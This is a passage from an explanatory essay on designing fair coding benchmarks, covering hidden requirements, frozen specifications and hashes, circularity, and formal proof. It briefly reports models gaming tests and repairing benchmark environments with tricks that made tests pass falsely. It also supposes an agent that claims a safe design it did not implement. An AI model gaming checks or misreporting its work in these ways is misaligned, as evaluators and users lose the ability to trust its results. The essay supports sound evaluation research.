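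The result is weak evidence of how often today's agents would fail such a review, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, the sample is tiny, and METR notes that both projects have unusually high standards. It does show that a program can pass fair tests and still fall short of what a maintainer expects. Most of these expectations were probably implied rather than left open, since METR describes both projects as highly structured and well documented, and all their discussions are public. The reviewers also reported each kind of shortcoming separately, so they never counted missing documentation as a failed test of behaviour.

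The disagreement over the Git task is also partly about how to classify requirements. A competent developer would surely know that a version-control program must not overwrite unrelated files. If so, that requirement is implied, and a test for it is fair even though the specification doesn't state it. The layout of the program's messages isn't implied, because a developer could choose any clear layout. But an evaluator shouldn't decide alone which requirements are implied, since task authors tend to find their own conventions obvious.

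Wu, in *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks*, takes a middle position. The task required agents to build a model of photosynthesis in a leaf and compared the results with a hidden reference model. An AI agent that Wu used to check the task tried other scientifically defensible equations and constants, and some of them failed badly. Wu refused to put the constants in the task text, because finding them was part of the scientific work. Wu instead named the family of models that the reference belonged to and left the agents to look up the equations and constants.

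Wu's rule is to give no more than "the context needed to make the target unique". An evaluator can follow it without giving away the answer. Before the specification named a model, S(x) contained the results of several respectable models. Naming one reduces S(x) to the results of that model, so an agent that then fails has made a real mistake.

### Scoring judgement separately

In *OCTAVE*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave out some requirements. In their benchmark, agents build complete browser games from 180 written descriptions. Each task has six public requirements and four hidden ones, called *Richness* requirements. In a game where players can destroy walls, a public requirement might be that enemies can use the new opening. A hidden one might be that enemies' paths stay consistent when the player destroys several walls in succession, or when an enemy is already following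 an outdated route.

This hidden requirement looks fair because it follows from applying the stated rule more than once. Li and colleagues say that all the Richness requirements follow naturally from the descriptions and add no new basic requirements. Experts in game development reviewed the tasks and requirements for clarity and feasibility. Their review is weaker evidence than having independent developers work out the requirements from the description alone, because the reviewers could already see the requirements.

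Across 11 combinations of model and agent software, the submissions met 33.2% of the public requirements and 32.5% of the hidden ones. The hidden score would probably be much lower if the hidden requirements were arbitrary. But the similarity is only modest evidence that they can be inferred, because the two sets check different things and may differ in difficulty. About a fifth of the submissions also scored zero on both sets because they were missing or judged unable to run. The scores depend, too, on a model that judged the source code without playing the games. When people checked 241 of its judgements, they considered 76% of the requirements met, compared with 47% for the model.

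Li and colleagues report the two scores separately and advise against merging them. For example, if each task has six public requirements and four hidden ones, an agent that meets 80% of the public requirements and 40% of the hidden ones scores 64% overall, and so does an agent that meets 60% and 70%. The first is better at following instructions and the second at anticipating what the user would want, but the combined score doesn't show this difference.

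Reporting separate scores resolves most of the objection about the Git task, because the evaluator can measure whether an agent foresees the danger without pretending that the task text mentioned it. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) also treats meeting unstated expectations as a separate ability from following explicit instructions. In one example, a user asks for a phone's "Do Not Disturb" setting during a medical appointment and may still want calls from emergency contacts to come through. Such expectations are easy to dispute, since another user might want complete silence.

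A separate score for hidden requirements still doesn't show why an agent failed them. It may not have thought of a requirement, or it may have tried to meet it and got it wrong. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) addresses this by giving agents the same projects with different amounts of information, from a vague request to the complete requirements. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent scores 40% from the vague request and 70% from the complete requirements. The missing information then accounts for 30 of the 60 points the agent lost with the vague request, and the other 30 are failures to build what the complete requirements described.

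Evaluators can also let the agent find out what is missing, which it cannot do when it has only a fixed text and no one to ask. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), a simulated user starts with a partial and possibly mistaken idea of the requirements, and the agent may ask questions before it submits. If the submission violates a requirement, the user sees a consequence, such as an order charged twice, and gives a new instruction. The benchmark measures whether the agent can deliver acceptable software while the stated requirements are still incomplete.

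None of these failures is evidence of gaming, so an evaluator who measures gaming by the difference between visible and hidden pass rates should exclude the tests of judgement. This applies even to an agent that thought of the safe design and chose a quicker one, which is careless but isn't faking a result unless the agent also claimed to have implemented the safe design.

The evaluator still has to show that a competent reader could infer each requirement in the judgement score. For the Git task, several experienced developers could each read the text, without seeing the tests or the reference solution, and list what the program must never do. If most of them mention overwriting files outside the project's folder, the evaluator has good grounds for including the test. An agent that misses a requirement only the task's author thought of has not shown poor judgement.

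## What a frozen specification fixes and what it does not

Each new reader or agent may find another gap in a specification, so an evaluator could keep revising it indefinitely. The revisions have to stop before grading begins, or two systems may receive different tasks under the same name. *Freezing* an evaluation means fixing its contents before the first graded run and using the same contents for every system.

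An evaluator should freeze more than the task text. The table lists four things to freeze and, for each, a later change that would alter a result for `parse_duration`.

| Frozen part | What it includes | A change that would alter a result |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The task text and any code, documents or visible tests supplied with it | A new sentence allows decimals |
| Hidden tests | Inputs, expected results and the rules for comparing them | The grader begins to accept an error for "1.5h" |
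| Environment | Language version, installed packages, time limits | The grader moves to Python 3.8, where a parser that calls `removesuffix` crashes |
| Scoring rule | Number of attempts and how test results combine into a score | The careful parser, which passes one hidden test of three, scores zero instead of a third |

Freezing the specification and tests before grading prevents an evaluator from changing either in response to results. Otherwise, an evaluator who sees one system's program reject "1.5h" could add a sentence about decimals before grading the next system, which would then have information that the first one lacked. An evaluator who dislikes a result could also add a test afterwards, perhaps on "1h 30m", even though the specification doesn't mention spaces.

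A frozen specification also gives every system the same wording, which can matter a great deal. In Ozer and Nti's study, for example, gaming disappeared once the instructions gave the specification priority over the tests. If a developer complains that the evaluator used an outdated draft, both sides can compare that draft with the frozen version.

Agents can work under different conditions even when the task text is the same. *GameEngineBench* (La, Jo and colleagues, 2026) contains 110 programming tasks in games built with Unreal Engine 5. La, Jo and colleagues ran the models through four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, and acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of the programs from those of the models. Cuadron and Gupta avoided this problem in their main comparison by running all ten models through the same agent program.

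### Proving that a text has not changed

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing "at most once" to "at least once" in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

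Before the first graded run, the evaluator publishes a hash of the final text somewhere with a reliable date. When the evaluator later releases the text, anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches the published one. A match shows that the released text is the one that existed on that date. Even an extra space at the end of a line changes the hash, so the evaluator has to release the exact file.

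The same method works for hidden tests, since an evaluator can publish the hash of a test file without revealing its contents. If the file is very short, however, someone could guess its contents, such as the single input "2h5s" with the expected output 7205, and hash the guess to see whether it matches. The evaluator can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and revealing the string only when the tests are released.

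A matching hash doesn't show that every system received the text, because showing that requires records of the runs. It also doesn't show that the text or the tests are good. Cuadron and Gupta, for example, identify each software environment in their benchmark, BOBA-Bench, by its hash. When some environments failed an automatic check, they had a model repair them, and a later audit found that some repaired environments passed only because of tricks. Some made a test report a failure on the old code when it had passed, so that the developers' change would seem to fix something. The hashes would not have revealed these tricks, because a hash identifies a rigged environment as reliably as a sound one. The researchers discarded all 32 suspect environments.

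### How BOBA-Bench reached its frozen text

BOBA-Bench gives an agent a chain of 20 requests to change the same project, each with its own specification. Its 280 chains contain only 4,404 distinct specifications because some chains overlap.

The language model that wrote the specifications from the developers' tests did not see the developers' code. It was instructed to describe exactly the behaviour the tests require and to name the functions and classes they call. It had to leave out the implementation, any mention of the tests, and anything the tests don't check.

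Two models then attempted the specifications *blind*, with access to the text and the existing project but not the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 made eight attempts at each of 14,921 candidates, and GPT-5.6 made eight at each one that Opus never solved. The released specifications come partly from these candidates and partly from a second group of projects that went through the same procedure.

| Result of the blind attempts | Candidates | Released specifications |
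|---|---|---|
| Solved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 8,695 (58.3%) | 3,183 (72.3%) |
| Solved only by GPT-5.6 | 816 (5.5%) | 263 (6.0%) |
| Solved by neither | 5,145 (34.5%) | 886 (20.1%) |
| Attempts incomplete | 265 (1.8%) | 72 (1.6%) |

A blind success is good evidence that the text contains enough information, though the model might occasionally have recalled the tested behaviour from memory instead of working it out from the text. When Cuadron and Gupta gave Claude Opus 4.8 the beginning of a change from one of these projects, it reproduced the rest almost word for word only 4.9% of the time.

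Failure is harder to interpret, because the task may simply be difficult. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 therefore checked the specifications that neither solver had implemented successfully, looking for behaviour that the tests require but the text omits. They flagged 294 specifications that could still have entered the benchmark. After these were rewritten, GPT-5.6 solved 75 of them in new blind attempts, but technical failures cut short the attempts on the other 219.

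Cuadron and Gupta kept an unsolved specification if the developers' own code passed its tests and neither model found a gap. They labelled 575 of the released specifications "hard but fair" on this basis. Discarding every unsolved task would have removed difficult tasks along with defective ones, and would have fitted the benchmark to two models they later evaluated. But as with the "1.5h" test, the developers' code can pass even when the tests check a hidden requirement, so the claim of fairness depends on the two models' judgement.

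The later results give it some support. When the evaluated models reached these specifications in a chain, they passed them only 0.9 to 3.6 percentage points less often than the ones a model had solved blind. The difference is surprisingly small, given that the evaluated models included Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, which had failed every blind attempt at them. The 20.1% describes the texts as of August 2026, and Cuadron and Gupta rewrote 22.7% of the specifications after that, which may partly explain the small difference.

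Those rewrites came from a review by three models from different companies, GLM-5.2, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Each reviewer saw the project's code and the hidden tests, but not the developers' solution, and judged whether the text gave a competent engineer everything needed to pass the tests without dictating how to write the program. A specification passed only if all three reviewers approved text with the same SHA-256 hash, so approval of an earlier draft didn't count towards a rewrite.

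In the first round, all three approved 4,989 of 6,688 specifications (74.6%). GPT-5.6 was the strictest and rejected 21.5%, compared with 12.0% for Fable and 10.6% for GLM. Models then rewrote contested texts, and each rewrite went back to all three reviewers. Cuadron and Gupta dropped the 62 specifications that remained contested. This cost them another 560, because a chain needs 20 consecutive requests and the gaps left some stretches too short. (The reviewers' agreement is not independent evidence of fairness, since the models that wrote and reviewed the texts had all seen the tests.)

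The rule was "Once frozen, nothing is edited". If a task failed a later check, the researchers dropped it instead of repairing it, even if it passed on a second try, because that showed only that its result could vary. In all, they reduced 439 candidate chains to 280, and the 22,400 files that define the remaining tasks match their frozen versions byte for byte.

The last 14 of those exclusions came after the evaluation runs. In each chain, a model had failed a hidden test when it built on its own code for the earlier requests, but passed the same test when it built on the developers' code. Cuadron and Gupta concluded that the test depended on how the developers had carried out an earlier request, which no specification stated. This comparison is better evidence of a hidden requirement than a failure alone, but a mistake in the model's earlier code that the earlier tests missed would produce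 the same pattern.

Cuadron and Gupta also changed part of the procedure after runs had begun. At first, the grader stopped a chain when an agent broke a test that had previously passed. The researchers later resumed every stopped chain from its saved state, with its remaining budget, and ran it through all 20 requests. The task text stayed frozen throughout and would not have revealed this change, which readers know about because the researchers reported it.

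### Revising first and grading afterwards

Preliminary runs expose gaps that reviewers miss, but the evaluator then has to decide what to do with the results. La and colleagues ran all eleven of their combinations of model and agent software, examined the failures, and revised the tests and instructions. They then froze both, had every combination attempt all 110 tasks again, and graded only the 1,210 new submissions.

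The researchers did not grade the old submissions with the new tests, although this would have saved a lot of computing time. The agents had written those programs from the old instructions and never saw the corrections. The researchers had also revised the tests after looking at those programs, so the tests might have suited those programs better than new ones.

The same eleven combinations took part before and after the revision, so comparisons among them are reasonably fair. A twelfth combination added later could be at a disadvantage, because it might interpret an ambiguous sentence in a way that none of the eleven did, and the preliminary runs would not have exposed the problem.

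Some ambiguity remained after the revisions. After the freeze, two experts who knew the engine well reviewed 195 of the graded submissions against the task texts, including 30 that they each reviewed independently. They disagreed about three of those 30, because the text was ambiguous or they were unsure how to interpret the program's behaviour. After discussion, they agreed with the grader on all three, so the frozen verdicts stood. However, an agent has no colleague with whom to discuss an unclear case.

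In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) focused on checking each test against the specification. In each of their 186 tasks, an agent must build an entire software project from a written specification. A software engineer and a language model first wrote the hidden tests and then the specification, and the engineer compared the two one assertion at a time. An *assertion* is a single check within a test, such as checking that "2h" gives 7200. If an assertion depended on a choice that the specification left open, they either stated the choice in the specification or relaxed the test to accept any reasonable one.

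This thoroughness is necessary because an agent solves a task only if it passes every test, and the median task has 38 tests. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of tests are unfair and that they are spread at random. A task with 38 tests would then have about a 32% chance (1 − 0.99³⁸) of including at least one unfair test. To bring that chance below 4%, the evaluator would have to cut the share of unfair tests to about 0.1%.

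Model reviewers then looked for remaining problems. Some checked the tests against the original project without reading the specification. Others checked the specification against the tests without seeing the original project, so they couldn't use its code to fill gaps in the text. Ding and colleagues also ran agents on the tasks and had a reviewer decide whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure.

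Ding and colleagues later repeated that last check on 744 attempts by four models. In 29 attempts (3.9%), the judge, Claude Opus 5, attributed at least one failed test to the task. If the grader ignored those tests, 16 of the 29 attempts would change from failed to solved. The other 13 would still fail because of the agents' own mistakes. These figures are estimates, and they warn that the judge may have missed requirements that follow from several parts of a long text. Claude Opus 5 was also one of the four models whose failures it judged.

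### A precedent from 1986

Knight and Leveson reported an experiment designed much like a modern benchmark in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They tested an assumption behind a method for making software more reliable, in which several teams write the same program and the computer follows the majority result. The method works best if programs written independently also fail independently.

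Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each student received 15 sets of input data with the expected outputs. Each finished program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, because a common set would have filtered out the same mistakes from every program. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million new random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a reference solution.

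Other researchers had already used the problem in a smaller experiment and found ambiguities in the specification, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification. The earlier experiment had also produced false failures, because two programs could do the same calculation in a different order and get slightly different numbers, which made one of them appear wrong. Knight and Leveson therefore gave every student a function that compared numbers to a limited precision and told them to use it for all such comparisons.

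The students still had a few questions about the specification. They and the researchers had to communicate by email so that nobody would pick up extra information in conversation. If a question revealed a general flaw in the specification, the researchers sent the answer to all 27 students. The specification was therefore not strictly frozen, because corrections could arrive while the students were working, but everyone received the same corrections before the final tests.

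The copies at the two universities also differed slightly in names and references to other documents, so their hashes would have differed even though the differences were harmless. A hash can show that two texts differ, but someone has to read them to decide whether the difference matters.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. However, two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson did not think that the specification had caused these shared faults. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. The specification covers both cases, so this was an ordinary error.

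The experiment drew years of criticism from researchers who favoured the voting method. Critics objected that the programmers had followed no set procedure for communication. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their paper described the procedure and that it was identical to their critics' own. The critics also contrasted the six-page specification with the 64-page one in one of their own studies. Knight and Leveson replied that they had deliberately left out algorithms and stated only what the program must do. Readers could check this because the original paper included the specification.

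### Repairing a defect after the freeze

Freezing a specification also preserves its mistakes. Sending a correction to every system works only if none has submitted its program yet, and editing the specification for systems tested later breaks the freeze.

Suppose an evaluator has frozen version 1.0 of the `parse_duration` task with 20 hidden tests. After grading, a reader points out that the test on "1.5h" expects 5400, although the specification doesn't define how to handle decimals. The evaluator should confirm this using only the specification and the test, without considering which systems failed. The evaluator then looks for the same defect in the other tests and finds one that expects 30 for "0.5m". The remaining 18 tests are fair.

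The evaluator then excludes both tests for every system, including systems that passed them, as Du and colleagues did with the defective pairs in CooperBench. If the evaluator stored the result of each test, no system has to run again. The remaining tests are still fair given the text the systems received.

The evaluator can also publish a version 2.0, with a new hash, that corrects the text. It might add the sentence "Raise an error for anything other than whole numbers followed by units" and change both tests to expect an error. Every system must then be run again on the new version. The table gives results for two programs written for version 1.0, the careful parser and a *decimal parser* that accepts decimals but gets "2h5s" wrong. The last column shows the results of mistakenly applying the new tests to these old programs.

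| Program | Version 1.0, all tests | Version 1.0, unfair tests excluded | Old program, version 2.0 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful parser | 18 of 20 | 18 of 18 | 20 of 20 |
| Decimal parser | 19 of 20 | 17 of 18 | 17 of 20 |

The decimal parser leads in the original results only because it happened to make the same choice as the reference solution. Once the evaluator excludes the unfair tests, the careful parser leads. In the last column, the new sentence is a hidden requirement for any program written before it existed, so the decimal parser fails two tests for accepting decimals, which its own specification allowed.

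The evaluator could instead loosen the two old tests to accept either the decimal result or an error. That would be fair to the old programs, but the evaluator would be deciding what to accept after seeing them. It is safer to report the scores with those two tests excluded and give the loosened scores separately.

The original results should stay available, marked with their version and an explanation of the defect, because other people may have relied on them and the exclusion could turn out to be a mistake. Scores from version 2.0 should go in a separate table, since a higher score may be due only to the clearer text.

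If the evaluator finds the defect after only half of the systems have run, there are two fair options. The evaluator can finish the remaining runs with the flawed text and then exclude the two tests for every system, or repair the text and start again with all the systems. Starting again takes more runs but keeps a test of how the systems handle decimals.

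## The circularity objection

The circularity objection is that the more closely an evaluator matches a specification to its tests, the less their agreement may prove. BOBA-Bench is open to this objection because a model wrote each specification from the hidden tests. The objection combines separate arguments about disclosure, shared mistakes and selection.

Benchmark makers mostly raise the circularity objection as a worry about their own work. The closest explicit charge of circularity is in Zietsman's *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026). Fawcett's *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) summarizes its argument as being that AI review without executable specifications is "structurally circular". Zietsman is criticizing AI review, however, not benchmarks that already have executable tests.

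### Texts written from the tests

The argument about disclosure has three steps:

1. The author writes the specification from the hidden tests.
2. To make those tests fair, the author has to include every requirement they check.
3. A system that reads the specification therefore knows what the hidden tests will check.

If so, the tests are hidden in name only, and a pass shows that the system can translate prose into code but little else.

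The steps describe many benchmarks accurately, but the conclusion goes too far, because the specification gives the rule but not the test inputs. Whoever wrote the hasty parser had read the rule that covers "2h5s" and still handled that input incorrectly.

A language model that has been given every rule can still choose test inputs that miss a mistake. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) gave a model the rules for some small Python functions and had it write one test per rule. One function splits a list into chunks, and a rule requires an error for any chunk size below 1. The model tested a size of 0, for which the faulty programs already raised an error, so it missed their failure on −1. Across four functions held back for replication, tests written from the rules caught 9 of 12 faulty programs.

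Larger programs give stronger evidence. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) had a model write specifications for 165 open-source applications from their test suites. Agents then wrote new test suites from the specifications alone. The researchers ran these suites on mutants, versions of each application with one requirement deliberately broken. The original tests catch every mutant, so an agent that could reconstruct them from the specifications would do the same. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 55.5%, and four of the six caught fewer than 40%. Some agents simply wrote too few tests, but Opus wrote only about 9% fewer than the original suites contain.

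The reply does fail for some texts. Consider this one:

> Write a function `parse_duration` that returns 7205 for "2h5s", 600 for "10m" and 25920 for "7h12m".

If the hidden tests use the same three inputs, a lookup table passes them all. This isn't gaming the tests, because the text specifies no other behavior. In the earlier notation, S(x) contains every possible result when x is any other input. The tests are fair and discriminating, but passing them shows only that the system can copy.

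Most specifications lie between this list and a general rule. An evaluator can find out where a specification lies by writing a program that handles only the inputs spelled out in the text and running it on the hidden tests. Any test this program passes measures copying, so the evaluator should replace its input with a new one that the same rule covers.

BOBA-Bench's specifications come closer to listing the hidden tests' cases than those of many benchmarks. Cuadron and Gupta report a median of 178 words of specification for each new hidden test, compared with roughly eight words per test in TestSuiteBench. Often, 178 words are enough to describe what a test checks, case by case, without mentioning the test.

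Two features of the benchmark limit this problem. First, an agent also has to fit its change into an existing project, where a median of 45 older tests must keep passing. Second, the main results compare agents given the same text but different starting code. Agents fail a request 9 to 19 percentage points more often when they build on an undetected mistake than when they build on the developers' code. A text that gave too much away would help them in both cases, so it can't easily explain the difference.

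Cuadron and Gupta acknowledge that their specifications and tests are not independent. They compared pass rates on specifications that models had rewritten during the review with pass rates on those left unchanged. If the rewriting had added answers to the specifications, the evaluated models should have passed the rewritten tasks more often. The difference ranged from −0.5 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the model. This is a weak check because the original authors had also seen the tests, and a leak common to both groups would not show up. The rewritten tasks may also have been harder, which could hide a leak.

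### Mistakes that text and tests share

Even a specification that gives nothing away can share its errors with the tests:

1. One author, or one reference solution, supplies both the specification and the expected results.
2. A mistake in that source can enter both.
3. Comparing the two can't reveal a mistake that they share.

Their agreement is then evidence of consistency, not of correctness.

Suppose the reference solution for `parse_duration` drops the seconds whenever there are no minutes, so it returns 7200 for "2h5s". An author working from the solution's recorded outputs might add "Ignore the seconds if there are no minutes" to the specification. The specification and the test now both require 7200, so the test is fair by definition, and a reviewer who compares the two will find nothing wrong.

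The agents in Trashchenkov's power-systems benchmark could expose the grader's off-by-one error only because the task description was not derived from the grader. If someone had written the description to match the grader's answers, the agents might have given the same wrong answers.

Fawcett reports two cases in which an accident of testing became a requirement. Fawcett built a tool that extracts a specification from a working application so that an agent can rebuild it. In two different applications, tests recorded how someone had measured the behaviour and not what the application should do, and an agent that followed them built the artefact into its program. For `parse_duration`, the equivalent would be a recording script that happens to log 5400 as "5400.0", followed by a specification that demands a decimal number. Fawcett treats the two cases as examples, not as a rate. (A notice that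 Fawcett added in October 2026 withdraws several of the study's other claims, including the claim that the tool's automatic checks enforced its rules.)

Omissions are harder to notice than errors. In another experiment, Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid input from the specifications of five functions and had the model write new tests. These tests caught only 6 of 30 faulty programs, compared with all 30 before, but every expected result in them was correct. An evaluator who compared the tests with the remaining rules would have found that they agreed and seen no sign that anything was missing.

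Evaluators can answer this argument by claiming only that a hidden-test evaluation measures whether a program conforms to its specification, even if the specification is mistaken. In the example above, a system must return 7200, not 7205, to conform. Measuring conformance is enough for an evaluator who wants to compare how well systems follow instructions or to detect a lookup table.

Matching the specification isn't enough for someone who cites the score as evidence that a system writes usable software, since anyone who types "2h5s" wants 7205 seconds, whatever the specification says. In fields such as cryptography or engineering, a program can match its specification and still be dangerous.

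The reply also assumes that everyone can tell what the text requires. If the text has two readings and its author decides which one counts, even a program's conformity to the text is in doubt. In one of Haeri and Ghelichi's comparisons, a model wrote tests for a Roman-numeral parser from a one-line task description, and some of the tests required an error for "IIII". The researchers count this as an invented requirement, because their rules forbid only invalid characters and their reference solution reads "IIII" as 4. Clock faces often show 4 that way, but a strict reader accepts only "IV". The researchers wrote the rules, the reference solution and the hidden tests themselves, so although the agreement of all three shows that the model's tests go beyond the rules, it can't show that a Roman-numeral parser should accept "IIII".

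### Completeness inferred from passing

A third argument concerns the use of results to judge the task itself:

1. The evaluator calls a specification complete because some system passed the tests from it.
2. The evaluator then reports passes by the same system as a measure of its ability.
3. Where no system passed, the evaluator has no evidence that the specification is complete.

The first two steps mean that a high score partly reflects how the evaluator chose the tasks. The third means that a failure can't prove gaming, since a missing requirement might explain it just as well.

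Suppose two equally good models can each solve 500 of 1,000 sound tasks, with 250 in common. If the evaluator keeps only the tasks that the first model solved in a trial, the first model scores 100% on those 500 tasks and the second scores 50%.

The circularity objection is too strong if the evaluator keeps every task regardless of the results. A single pass is evidence that the system is capable and that the specification was sufficient for that system. Circularity becomes a problem when the evaluator uses results to drop tasks or revise specifications, or treats a high pass rate as proof that the remaining failures are fair.

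TestSuiteBench shows both the problem and its limits. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the specifications. Egashira and colleagues then had agents write programs and tests from the drafts, sorted the failures by whether the agent or the text caused them, and revised the text. They repeated this until they attributed fewer than 5% of the failures among the generated tests to the text. They later took the evaluated models' high pass rates as confirmation that the specifications covered all the requirements in enough detail.

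That reasoning is close to circular for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose programs passed 86.9% of the original tests. But Claude Opus 5 reached 91.8% and GPT-6 Astra 92.7%, so models other than the one that wrote the texts could understand them too. These two models still failed 7–8% of the tests, and the pass rates don't show whether those failures were ordinary errors or signs of hidden requirements.

The remedy is to have people or systems that aren't being graded judge whether a text is complete. BOBA-Bench only partly meets this standard, because its two blind solvers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, were also among the ten models it ranks. About 37% of the candidates that at least one of them solved reached the final benchmark, compared with 17% of those that neither solved. The advantage to the two models, if any, was small, since GPT-5.6 finished eighth of ten and Opus 4.8 finished last, although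 they might have done even worse on an unfiltered set.

Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether models from the same families as the three reviewers gained more from the rewritten texts than other models did. In one set of runs, the reviewers' families gained 1.0 percentage point less (95% interval, 0.2 to 1.8 points less). In the main protocol, they gained 0.8 points more (interval, −0.3 to 1.9). These results make a large advantage unlikely. However, nine of the ten models in the main evaluation belong to the Claude, GPT or GLM families, which supplied the reviewers, so the comparison group appears to be a single model, Kimi K3.

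A human review will be more informative. Cuadron and Gupta have prepared one but not yet reported it. It covers 80 requests:

- 30 that neither model solved blind,
- 20 that were the first failure in a chain no model completed,
- 18 that an earlier analysis flagged as contradicting the tests of a previous request,
- 12 controls.

Two people will judge each request without seeing the developers' solution or any model's results, and a third will settle disagreements. The reviewers won't know which models passed, so that can't influence their judgement. The researchers also fixed the sample and the analysis in advance. The sample is small, though. Even if the reviewers find no defects among the 30 unsolved requests, the true defect rate in that group could be nearly 10%, since 0.905³⁰ is about 0.05.

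### Separate authors and outside standards

An evaluator can avoid this circularity by having one person write the specification and another write the tests from that text alone. Any disagreement between them then points to a sentence in the specification that needs attention.

Whether the second author sees the code matters a great deal. Haeri and Ghelichi compared tests that a model wrote from a full list of rules with tests it wrote from a one-line task description. In one experiment, they also showed the model the program under test, in 24 cases where that program was faulty. The tests based on the description caught 7 of the 24 faults when the model had not seen the code and none when it had, because the model treated the faulty behaviour as intended. The tests based on the rules caught all 24 either way, because the written rules gave the model a basis for expecting something other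 than what the program did.

A specification does not always protect the tests so well. *SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different team from ImpossibleBench's) gave agents a single written requirement, a real project and a reference solution, and asked them to write checks for that requirement. Checks count as *faithful* if they reject a program that violates the requirement and accept every correct program in the benchmark. None of the four agents wrote faithful checks for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. The researchers then repeated the experiment on 100 of the tasks, replacing the reference solution with the violating program. The agents knew that the requirement was the standard and that the program might be wrong.

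| Model | Rejects some correct program | Rejects the correct reference solution | Faithful, correct program shown | Faithful, violating program shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21% | 4% | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19% | 4% | 52% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% | 15% | 52% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 12% | 0% | 68% | 39% |

The first two columns of figures come from the runs with the correct program. Every agent was much less reliable with the violating program. When their own checks rejected it, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually concluded that the checks were wrong. The other two usually blamed the program, but also added requirements that the text did not contain.

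The two studies' results probably differ because their tasks did. Haeri and Ghelichi's model worked out one expected result per rule for a small function and never ran the program. The agents in SpecGuardBench could run their checks on the code and revise any check that disagreed with it. A test author who is free to change every test that disagrees with the reference solution will end up with tests that match it.

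Separate authors can still make the same assumption. Haeri and Ghelichi had a model write three independent sets of tests for a function that turns a positive integer into a spreadsheet column name. All three required an error for 0, although the text defines behavior only for positive integers. Knight and Leveson's students, working separately at two universities, also made some of the same mistakes.

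A disagreement also doesn't show that the text is at fault, so someone still has to read the text and decide which side is wrong. When four models wrote test suites from BOBA-Bench specifications alone, only 30–56% of the suites accepted the developers' correct code. But a suite rejects correct code if even one of its tests is wrong. In TestSuiteBench, 88% of the tests that agents wrote from specifications were valid on average. At that rate, if errors were independent, the probability that a suite would accept a correct program would be 0.88⁵, or about 0.53, for five tests and about 0.28 for ten.

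A published standard provides a reference outside the benchmark to check against. For six further tasks, Haeri and Ghelichi took the difficult cases from standards they had not written, such as the colour notation for web pages and the checksum in ISBN-10 book numbers. Tests based on the rules caught every faulty program, while tests based on the short description caught 32%. The researchers chose which standards to use but could not change them to suit their method.

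However, standards exist for only a small part of what people ask programmers to build, and a model that has memorized a popular standard may meet requirements that the task text omits. Haeri and Ghelichi also used established libraries, including Python's own, to decide which results were correct. A library is independent of the evaluator, but it is still a reference solution, so tests based on it can also require its incidental behavior.

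### Correct and broken programs

Most benchmark makers confirm that their reference solution passes the tests. This reveals little when the author of the tests could see that solution. In SpecGuardBench, 75 of the 400 sets of checks across the four agents rejected some correct program, but only 23 rejected the reference solution, so running that solution alone would have missed the other 52.

To find those 52, Zhong and colleagues had a model write, for each requirement of a feature, a program that violates only that requirement. Because the program meets the neighbouring requirements, the researchers can also use it as an alternative correct solution when they test the checks for those requirements. Checks that merely copy the reference solution will often reject it.

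The method has its own circularity. Claude Opus 5 wrote the violating programs, GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether they violated only the intended requirement, and the researchers graded both models on the benchmark. GLM-5.3, which had no part in this, still scored highest by a narrow margin. Two of the researchers also reviewed 50 tasks by hand, and their final judgement matched the models' decisions 98% of the time. As in GameLogicBench, a finite set of alternatives can still fail to expose checks that demand too much.

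Deliberately broken programs can show whether a grader rejects what it should, but used alone they can make bad tests look good. Haeri and Ghelichi made 147 broken versions of ten functions. Tests written from the short description caught 141 of them, and tests written from the rules caught 138. One function converts seconds to text and should omit units that are zero, so that 3,600 seconds becomes "1h". The tests written from the description required "1h 0m 0s", so they would have rejected the correct program. Yet they caught all 18 broken versions of the function, while the tests written from the rules caught 14. When the researchers used the description-based tests to guide repairs, none of the resulting programs was correct.

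An evaluator therefore needs both correct and faulty programs. Egashira and colleagues discard any test that fails on the original application before they count how many mutants a suite catches. This keeps tests that reject every program from inflating the score, but it also treats the original application's behavior as correct.

### Formal proof

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, propose a more radical remedy. The evaluator writes the specification as a mathematical statement in a language such as Lean 4, and the system must prove that its program satisfies it. A small, trusted program checks the proof. The statement's *precondition* defines which inputs the program must handle, and its *postcondition* defines what must be true of the results. A valid proof covers every input that meets the precondition, including any that a test suite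 might miss.

This answers the argument about disclosure, because there are no hidden inputs to reveal. It also removes hidden requirements, provided the system receives the formal statement, because the checker checks the code against nothing else. The evaluator has to decide how to treat "1.5h" before grading, either by excluding it in the precondition or by stating the permitted results in the postcondition.

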